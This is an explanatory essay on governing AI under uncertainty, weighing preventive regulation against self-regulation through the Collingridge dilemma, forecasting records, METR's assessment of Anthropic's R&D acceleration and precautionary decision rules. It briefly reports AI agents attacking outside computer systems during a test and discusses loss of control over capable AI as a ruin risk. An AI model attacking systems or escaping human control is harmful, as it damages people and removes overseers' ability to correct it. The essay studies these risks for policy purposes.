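# Preventive regulation or self-regulation: how to govern AI when its course cannot be predicted

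## What do the two sides disagree about?

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies and outside pressures that limit how people build and use artificial intelligence. Both sides of a long-running dispute in the field accept that nobody can reliably predict what AI systems will be able to do in a few years, or what harm they will cause. One side concludes that the state should set binding limits before the harm appears (preventive regulation). The other concludes that constraints should emerge step by step, partly from rules that companies write and enforce on themselves (self-regulation) and partly from markets, courts and public pressure.

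On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and other technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). By 30 November, some of the signatories were asking for limits that would bind everyone (VandeHei and Allen, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). By then David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, was dismissing the most detailed of these plans as regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the firms they govern.

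### When, and by whom

The dispute mixes two separate questions, when a constraint applies and who sets it. A constraint can apply before a harm (ex ante), as standards and approvals do, or after it (ex post), as lawsuits, fines and recalls do. Either the state or the industry can set it. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of constraint.

| | Before harm | After harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
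| **Set by the state** | A law requires developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release | A court orders a developer to pay damages to someone its model injured |
| **Set by the industry** | A company writes a safety framework and tests its own models against it | A company withdraws a model of its own accord after an incident |

Preventive regulation is the top-left cell. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals for stricter law, points out that several US states already require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices, which is a mild version of preventive regulation. The state can act after harm without a new AI statute. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, a 2023 essay, starts from the common-law duty of care, under which a provider must identify and reduce the ill effects of its product and can face legal action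 if it doesn't. Self-regulation fills the bottom row. Its main instrument is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

People often mistake an argument about when to make rules for an argument about who should make them, or the reverse. Evidence that waiting for harm is reckless supports the left-hand column, but it doesn't settle whether a legislature or a company should write the rules. Evidence that officials understand AI poorly counts against the top row, but it is no reason to wait. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made the second argument in 2023. He accepted that AI companies need limits on their behaviour, but said that nobody in government could get them right and that the companies should define them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's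 chief executive, that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but disputes who should have the power to slow that race and objects to letting the industry police itself.

A proposal can also fall into more than one cell. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combines an outline for legislation with steps that Anthropic takes voluntarily.

People who agree that the state should write AI rules, and that the rules should apply before harm occurs, can still disagree about what the rules should require. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability. Nine days later, Brookings recounts, he warned that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the European Union's planned AI Act. The Act is also a set of state rules that apply before harm occurs, but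 Altman explained that "the details really matter."

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the classic statement of the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but doesn't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time those effects are plain, control has become costly and slow. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes a shorter version of the first point, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

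A technology is hard to change once it is in wide use, for reasons that are partly technical and partly political. Companies, workers and users have adjusted to it by then, and many of them have an interest in keeping it as it is. Cars are the standard example. Industrial countries began to clean them up only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road.

Collingridge called this a dilemma without ever writing it out as one. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, did so, roughly as follows:

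1. A technology is either at an early stage or at a late stage.
2. At an early stage, nobody knows what to change.
3. At a late stage, change is expensive, difficult and time-consuming.
4. So either nobody knows what to change, or change is expensive, difficult and time-consuming.

The argument is valid in this form, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to deny a premise. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that recasts the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control, weakens the second premise. A technology can be new while the way it does harm is familiar. A new factory process, for example, still emits known chemicals, and regulators can work out where those will go without understanding the process. The article counts most of the big successes in environmental and safety regulation over about forty years as cases of this type, in which control lagged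 behind the technology and then caught up.

There are two reasons not to carry that comfort straight over to AI. The article itself says that lagging and catching up counts as success only where nature is forgiving enough, with no sudden collapse and nothing irreversible in the meantime. It also lists the kinds of risk that societies have handled badly: those with newly identified causes, those that depend heavily on how people respond to the technology, and those that come from diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI looks a lot like the last of these, and arguably like all of them. (Some harms from AI are familiar, though. Fraud is still fraud when a machine does the talking.)

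Collingridge tried to solve the dilemma by attacking the third premise. If late change is expensive, people should choose technologies that remain inexpensive to change. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars constantly cite the dilemma but seldom engage with this part of his work. The remedies they list include keeping several technical options open, making a system's performance less sensitive to error, managing how deeply it becomes entrenched, and making experts less dogmatic. Collingridge also preferred many small units of production to a few very large ones that depend on specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, does poorly by that measure. Croy objects that ease of correction usually comes with high control costs, so a society that keeps everything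 correctable pays for flexibility it may never use.

Both sides can cite Collingridge, but they tend to rely on different premises. People who want immediate limits point to the third, arguing that delay removes the chance to act easily. Those who want rules to emerge rely on the second, because a rule that officials write in ignorance may restrict the wrong thing. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a long book on global AI governance, cites early attempts to regulate cyberspace as examples of over-extension.

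### The pacing problem

The Collingridge dilemma is often discussed together with the "pacing problem", the claim that law moves more slowly than technology. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) puts this more strongly, claiming that legal institutions are structurally unable to keep up. The two ideas are easy to confuse, but the dilemma concerns knowledge and would remain even if a parliament could pass a law overnight, whereas the pacing problem concerns speed and could hold back even a parliament that knew exactly what to do.

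In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that shares its title with Anthropic's proposals, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a full day to greet another tree. He writes that AI models went in four years from barely producing a line of working code to writing most of the code at the leading AI developers by 2026. Besides the speed of technology, *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) blames government's lag behind technology on citizens, who adopt new tools quickly and soon expect better ones, and on governments that have grown more dysfunctional.

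The claim is too strong as a general rule. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of US state laws on AI that rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024, while national policy largely stalled. The count doesn't show whether the laws fit the systems of their day, but it does suggest that law can move at different speeds.

The pacing problem, that law changes more slowly than technology, doesn't by itself favour either side. One response is to start early and build agencies that can adjust quickly, as Brookings recommended in 2023. Another is to leave governance to people who already keep up with the technology, most of whom work for AI companies.

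### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

So far, "nobody knows" has referred to several different conditions. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew the basic distinction between chances people can calculate and chances they can't. Later writers added a third, worse condition.

Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can put probabilities on them. For example, the developers of a program that reads chest X-rays can run it on ten thousand scans with known diagnoses, count the tumours it misses, and expect a similar miss rate in hospitals with similar patients and equipment.

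Under *uncertainty*, people know what could happen but have no reliable probabilities. Voice-cloning fraud is a good example. The US Federal Trade Commission has warned, according to Brookings, that a scammer can imitate someone with as little as three seconds of recorded speech. People understand the harm, but they can't derive next year's losses from last year's because the tools change and criminals adapt to the defences.

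Under *deep uncertainty*, people cannot agree on the possible outcomes, their probabilities or the right model of the system. The obvious example is whether humans could lose control of a much more capable AI. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in a November 2026 memo, quoted by VandeHei and Allen, that even a perfectly aligned system (one that reliably pursues what its makers intend) might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Someone who doubts this may reject the whole picture of how such a system would behave, rather than just assign a lower probability to the same event, and there are no past cases to settle the disagreement.

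The distinction matters because a rule that suits one condition can fail in another. *The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025), a paper mainly about quantum technology, criticises the EU's AI Act on this ground. According to the paper, the Act favours risk categories that officials define in advance, or at least can calculate, and so is based on the assumption that they can also contain the risk in advance. This approach works for the X-ray program, but it is much less clear that it works for systems whose abilities surprise their own developers.

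### Two errors, and who has to prove what

Anyone deciding whether to restrict an AI system whose risks are not fully known can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a restriction on a safe system, as when a regulator blocks a tutoring model that would have harmed no one. A *missed harm* is a failure to restrict an unsafe one, as when a regulator approves a model that intruders then use to break into a hospital's network. Without better evidence, making one error rarer usually makes the other more common.

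A little arithmetic shows how people with the same evidence can part ways. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *M* the cost of a missed harm and *F* the cost of a false alarm. Allowing the model costs *pM* on average, and restricting it costs (1 − *p*)*F*. Restriction is the cheaper choice when *pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If regulating needlessly is as bad as failing to prevent a harm, preventive regulation is justified when the probability of harm is above 50%. If failing to prevent the harm is nine times as bad, that threshold drops to 10%. Two people who both put the probability at 20% will therefore disagree about whether to regulate if one holds the first view and the other holds the second, though neither has misread the evidence.

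It's also hard to learn from experience how harmful too much or too little regulation is. A regulator who blocks a safe model may never find out that it was safe, since nobody gets to use it. The harms of a released model can be just as hard to detect. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that the benefits of an innovation are typically concrete and immediate, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and unanticipated. Each side can therefore argue, with some justification, that people overlook the error it warns about.

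Under deep uncertainty the formula stops helping, because people don't agree on *p*, *M* or *F*. The decision then depends on the burden of proof, meaning who has to produce the evidence, how much of it, and what happens if nobody can. Suppose a company tests a new model and finds no sign that it could help someone make a biological weapon, but the tests might have missed something. The company may have to withhold the model if it must show that the model is safe, but can release it if the regulator must show that it is dangerous. The precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay protection, moves the burden towards the developer. Permissionless innovation, the default that people may use new technology without prior approval, puts the burden on whoever wants to restrict the technology.

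The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. Migineishvili and colleagues report the criticism that ex ante risk regulation can hide the harms that are hardest to quantify. The 18 US state committee reports on AI that they analysed consistently emphasised benefits more than risks, and their discussion of risks was often cursory.

Takahashi (2026), in *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations*, tries to describe such disagreements without accusing anyone of stupidity or bad faith. While the EU was drafting its AI Act, all parties could see the same technical benchmarks, civil society reports and industry assessments, and they still reached conclusions that ran from prohibition to voluntary governance. Takahashi traces differences of this sort to four settings in how a person reasons:

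- which grounds the person trusts, for instance logs and statistics over a hard-to-express sense of danger;
- how many rival hypotheses the person keeps alive;
- how much new evidence it takes to change the person's mind;
- how far ahead the person looks.

In this account, people who favour precaution give more weight to concerns that are hard to document, continue to consider worst cases and look further ahead. This contrast is stylised and not based on measurements of real participants, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a finding.

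Takahashi more usefully distinguishes two depths of disagreement. Sometimes people share a picture of the world and differ only in these settings. They can then make progress by stating the settings openly, for example by agreeing on whether they are discussing the next two years or the next thirty. In other cases, years of reading different things have given people different pictures of the world, and Takahashi advises looking for an observation that the two pictures predict differently. Such evidence could change people's estimates of *p*, but it would not establish how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm. For AI, an obvious place to look is the record of past forecasts, since both sides base their case on how badly people predict the technology.

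## How well has anyone predicted the course of AI?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of those concerned how well AI systems would do on particular tests, and the systems did better than either group expected. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

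| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score they reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score they reached on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score they reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

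An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries, so the Olympiad result alone wouldn't prove anyone a bad forecaster. Four misses in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they aren't independent, because all four resulted from better language models.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they didn't simply underrate new technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50.

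Across the 38 questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't occur or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still didn't beat extending the trend. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on existential risk by 2100, so neither side of the regulation debate can claim that the better forecasters agree with it.

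Sudden jumps on benchmarks (standard tests for AI) are weaker evidence of surprise than the tournament, although people often cite them. A jump is only a surprise if someone expected less. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the best model scored 8% in early 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). But the exam's creators had guaranteed a low starting point by filtering out questions that the leading models of the time could answer. They also wrote in their original paper that scores above 50% by the end of 2025 were plausible. In addition, Fable 5.2 could use software tools, which the first models tested on the exam could not.

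The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as 3D modelling, architecture and video animation. Human reviewers compare each AI submission with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

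Better models account for only part of this. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the July results, the testers added a second AI agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for repairs. They also gave the top-scoring model up to $150 per project, against $50 for its rivals, because it cost more to run. Anyone forecasting the score in 2025 would have needed to foresee those choices as well as the model.

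### Promises and fears that came too early

In August 2016 Ford announced that it would have cars without steering wheels carrying passengers in a ride-hailing service by 2021. It shut down Argo AI, its self-driving venture, in 2022. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to monitor it. Both companies had investors to impress, which is a reason to give their predicted dates less weight. But Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2020, years before the technology spread to other places.

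The best-known early fear about language models concerned GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first released only a small version, warning that people might use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It then released larger versions in stages, and when it published the full model that November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The fear may have been misplaced, or the staged release may have given people time to prepare. Nine months with mostly weaker versions is too little evidence to tell which. Much better text generators reached the public within four years, and people did use them for spam and fraud, so OpenAI may have been wrong mainly about the timing.

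Before the 2024 elections, many people expected a flood of deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images). In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, citing the coming elections and AI. There were real cases, including a New Hampshire robocall that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in the primary. But at the end of the year, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number,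 and fact-checkers see only part of what circulates, but a flood should still have been visible.

None of this shows how often forecasts about AI fail, since people remember these cases because they went wrong.

### Capability, speed, use and harm

People who call AI unpredictable may mean that no one can predict what the systems will be able to do, how quickly they will improve, how widely and for what purposes people will use them, or what harm will follow. The deepfake forecasters were right that AI would be able to make convincing fakes cheaply, but wrong about how people would use the fakes and how much harm would result.

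*Capability* is uneven, and nobody has learned to forecast well where models will be strong or weak. In November 2026, sixteen months after the Olympiad gold, METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published new tests of skills relevant to AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported the results. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One likely reason for the gap is that developers can train a model by trial and error where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but find this much harder where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm.

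Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found the same unevenness when it tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models scored 65% on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that even these two newer models fell short of the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

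The speed of progress looks more regular. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined as the time skilled people typically take for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first estimated that this horizon doubled about every seven months. By early 2026 the figure for recent models was about three and a half months, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The post also sketched a return to seven-month doublings by the end of the year. That slowdown had not arrived by November, when the doubling time was 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

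Task length has grown exponentially throughout, but the rate changed, and a small change in the rate has large effects. Over two years, task length grows by a factor of about 11 if it doubles every seven months, and about 116 if it doubles every three and a half months.

What the trend measures is also disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares it with data that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs in their internal work. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, the ratios were above 110. Naam's comparison suggests that anyone who reads the trend as a forecast of ordinary office work will expect too much too soon, though it doesn't refute the trend on tidy, checkable tasks.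 On the Remote Labor Index, the time a project takes a human isn't a good guide to whether AI can do it.

The use of AI has grown quickly, but not at a constant rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and, on an annualised basis, eightfold in the first part of 2026. Revenue is a rough measure of use and doesn't show what people use the models for.

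The effects of using AI are even harder to predict. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on the platform Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand in the fields most exposed to language models fell by about 7%. The researchers also found that education, job history and client ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. Someone who had correctly forecast the fall in demand could easily have missed this change in what predicted hiring.

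*Harm* is the hardest of the four to predict because it depends on the other three and on how attackers and defenders behave. It has no trend line comparable to the one for task length. Amodei (2026) makes an unusually specific forecast in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Writing in September 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside computer systems during a test, he worried that within six to twelve months (March to September 2027) a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

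### How fast is Anthropic moving?

Amodei's main reason for alarm was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. To test that claim, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. On 5 November they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

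Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the main evidence, an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities.

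METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was confident the cause was not faster growth in computing power for training. But METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said this information could speed up other developers. That is plausible if the evidence shows how to make progress faster,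 but the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of that report was less sure, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). It put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

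### What can a rule rest on?

Computing power is the best measure for a law written today to use as a numerical threshold. Developers can count it and estimate it before they start training. It has also grown fairly steadily. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computing power used in the largest training runs had increased four- to fivefold each year since 2010. Officials can therefore use it to define which models a law covers and roughly predict how many will soon exceed the threshold.

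A legal threshold based on computing power may not keep covering models of the same ability. Epoch researchers estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a model exactly at the threshold with an eighth of the computing power two years later, and the law wouldn't cover the new model. METR's finding that extra computing power didn't cause the speed-up at Anthropic also suggests that a fixed threshold can become outdated. The threshold therefore needs a date for revision. The time-horizon trend can help lawmakers set that date, though it depends too much on the choice of tasks to serve as a legal limit itself.

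Legislators can avoid forecasting when AI will gain a capability by attaching a duty to a test result. For example, a law could require extra security once a test finds that a model can break into a well-defended network. The law then depends on the accuracy of the test, which may miss an ability or exaggerate it.

Such a rule can also work with cruder measurements than a speed limit would need. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a reliable scale, on which one extra point always means the same amount of improvement. Benchmarks can still show roughly which of two models is better, which is enough to apply a threshold but not to enforce the "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" that Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree on. METR's estimates for Anthropic range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so if the law limited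 progress to twice the old pace, a company and a regulator could use the same data to argue opposite sides of whether the company had complied.

Rules that depend on a forecast of use or harm are the most likely to go out of date. EU legislators built the AI Act around the intended uses of AI systems and had to add general-purpose models late in the process. A law can, however, require companies to report how people use their models and what goes wrong, which doesn't depend on predicting either.

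## Why might uncertainty justify limits before harm is shown?

If nobody can forecast what harm AI will cause, a government that waits for good evidence of danger may still be waiting when the harm arrives. The precautionary case for preventive regulation starts from this worry. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some AI systems may cause serious or irreversible harm.
2. Conclusive evidence of the danger will probably come late, perhaps only with the harm itself.
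3. Limits that a government sets now can prevent some of that harm at an acceptable cost.
4. So the government should not wait for conclusive evidence before it sets limits.

The conclusion depends as much on the third premise as on the first, though public arguments about AI mostly concern the first. A government can accept that a danger is real and still have no limit that would reduce it without unreasonable drawbacks.

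### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known wordings of the precautionary principle come from environmental policy. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures.

Six years later, 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and agreed on a stricter wording. Their statement, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), called for precautions against any "threats of harm to human health or the environment", even before science has fully established cause and effect. It also placed the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the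 public".

The Rio wording is weak because it removes an excuse for inaction without requiring anyone to act. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) distinguishes the weak version, in which lack of certainty is not a reason against precautions, from the strong version, in which it is a reason for them. The Wingspread wording is strong, and it drops Rio's condition that measures be cost-effective and its restriction to serious or irreversible damage.

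Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, counts more than twenty definitions of the precautionary principle and adds a "super-strong" one from US Senate testimony in 2002. Brent Blackwelder, the president of Friends of the Earth, wanted governments to stop risky activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Taken literally, this requires certainty, a stricter standard than criminal courts use. No general-purpose AI model could meet Blackwelder's standard. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

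Precaution doesn't have to mean a ban. In 2025, several developers tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. According to Bengio and colleagues, they still released the models, but with additional safeguards. Acting because they could not show the models were safe was strongly precautionary, but the action itself was fairly mild.

### The least bad worst case

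Strong precaution needs a justification, because ignorance doesn't obviously favour doing something over doing nothing. One justification is the maximin rule, which is to consider only the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that releasing a model could bring a gain of 100 or a loss of 1,000, while withholding it could bring no gain or a loss of 10. A decision-maker following maximin would withhold it.

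The rule needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive under deep uncertainty. It also gives absurd advice in ordinary life, where it would stop people from ever crossing a road to meet a friend. In a 2006 paper the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limited the rule to cases that meet certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls's theory of justice:

- the decision-makers have no reliable information about probabilities;
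- they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the options they reject have outcomes that they cannot accept;
- the outcomes they consider are realistic.

The last condition has several names, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement", which the philosopher Hopster mentions. The condition is meant to ensure that nobody has to take precautions against every catastrophe someone can imagine.

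Losing control of a very capable AI arguably meets the condition about probabilities. Many other harms don't, because a rough range of probabilities is enough for ordinary analysis. *‘We simply do not know’* gives the example of a risk between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 20,000 for a population of 10 million. If the risk is of death, that means 250 to 500 expected deaths, which a regulator can weigh against the cost of preventing them.

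Maximin's condition that people care little about further gains is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. People care a great deal about the medicines and scientific discoveries that AI might bring, so maximin only weakly supports halting AI development altogether. It better supports a narrow limit, such as requiring developers to finish certain safety tests before release, because a few weeks' delay sacrifices little of those gains.

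Buchak proposes a less extreme rule than maximin. It gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring good ones. Suppose a full release is worth 10 if it goes well and 0 if it ends in disaster, while a restricted release is worth 9.3 for certain. With a 5% chance of disaster, the full release has an expected value of 9.5, higher than that of the restricted release. A cautious person might instead square the probability of the good outcome, which lowers the full release's score to about 9.0 and makes restriction the better choice. If the chance of disaster falls to 1%, the full release scores 9.8 under the same rule and is the better choice. Maximin would favour restriction in both cases.

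Buchak argues, in work on climate policy, that people who choose for others without knowing how much risk those others would take should be as cautious as a reasonable person could be. Officials who regulate AI are in much the same position. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) supports this approach by arguing that an aversion to bad outcomes justifies precaution better than an aversion to unknown probabilities does. If that is right, uncertainty is not the main reason for caution, and someone who knew the exact odds might still have reason to be careful.

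### Small chances of ruin

A gambler who repeatedly takes a small chance of losing everything will eventually lose everything, and can't return to the table. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, build their case on this kind of loss, which they call ruin. If each exposure carries an independent chance *q* of ruin, the chance of ruin at some point in *n* exposures is

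1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

They use one in ten thousand as an example of a risk that seems small on each occasion. The total grows like this:

| Number of exposures | Total chance of ruin |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

Someone who judges each small risk of ruin separately will accept them all, and so accept near-certain ruin without deciding to. A regulator who approves AI models one at a time could make the same mistake.

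The arithmetic depends on the chance of ruin staying the same. If it started at one in ten thousand and halved with each exposure, the total chance would never exceed one in five thousand, however many exposures followed. AI developers learn from experience, which lowers the risk, but they also build more capable models, which may raise it.

The exposures may also not be independent. If a type of model is either controllable or not, a thousand safe releases are some evidence that it is. Taleb and colleagues reject arguments from past survival when ruin is possible, but they also argue that natural variation is practically harmless because the earth has survived trillions of such variations over three billion years. So they accept a safety record if it is long enough, and frontier AI has a record of only a few years.

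They apply the principle narrowly. They consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis adequate for local or recoverable harm, and exclude nuclear energy from the principle on that ground, but they recommend severe limits on genetically modified organisms. Most harms from AI would also fall outside the principle, including voice-cloning fraud, because society recovers from them. Loss of control is the clearest candidate for ruin, because AI systems would be operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas.

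Taleb and colleagues claim that ruin is effectively an infinite harm because it lasts forever, so any chance of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit. But restriction might lead to ruin too, for example by delaying a system that could have stopped a deadly pandemic. Both choices then risk infinite harm, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either. The philosopher Neil Manson raised a general version of this objection in 2002. A regulator can respond by asking which path is more likely to end in ruin, but that requires the probability estimates that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

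### Fat tails

In a 2009 paper on climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman gave a related argument about how quickly disasters become less likely as they grow larger. A distribution has a thin tail if the probability falls fast and a fat tail if it falls slowly. Taleb and colleagues illustrate the difference with weight, which has a thin tail, and wealth, which has a fat one. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined.

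The table below uses invented numbers. In the thin-tailed case, a disaster ten times as large is a thousand times less likely. In the fat-tailed case, it is only five times less likely. The expected loss is the damage multiplied by its probability.

| Damage | Chance (thin tail) | Expected loss (thin tail) | Chance (fat tail) | Expected loss (fat tail) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 10% | $100 million | 10% | $100 million |
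| $10 billion | 0.01% | $1 million | 2% | $200 million |
| $100 billion | 0.00001% | $10,000 | 0.4% | $400 million |
| $1 trillion | 0.00000001% | $100 | 0.08% | $800 million |

A regulator can ignore everything below the first row if the tail is thin. If the tail is fat, the last row matters most, and each further row would add even more.

Weitzman argued that people have observed too few extreme events to be sure how widely outcomes can spread. Allowing for that doubt fattens the tail of the distribution, making extreme events more likely than a best guess alone would suggest. If losses also hurt more and more as people approach destitution, the expected loss can grow without limit. Weitzman took this as a warning that the results of cost-benefit analysis may depend on assumptions about extremes that nobody can check, not as a reason for society to spend everything it has on prevention.

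The harms from AI may well have a fat tail. Taleb and colleagues attribute fat tails largely to interdependence, and cite the 2008 financial crash as an example. Years of calm data before the crash had hidden how easily one firm's failure could spread to others. A few AI models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. A regulator who estimates risk by averaging recent AI incidents could therefore miss most of the expected loss.

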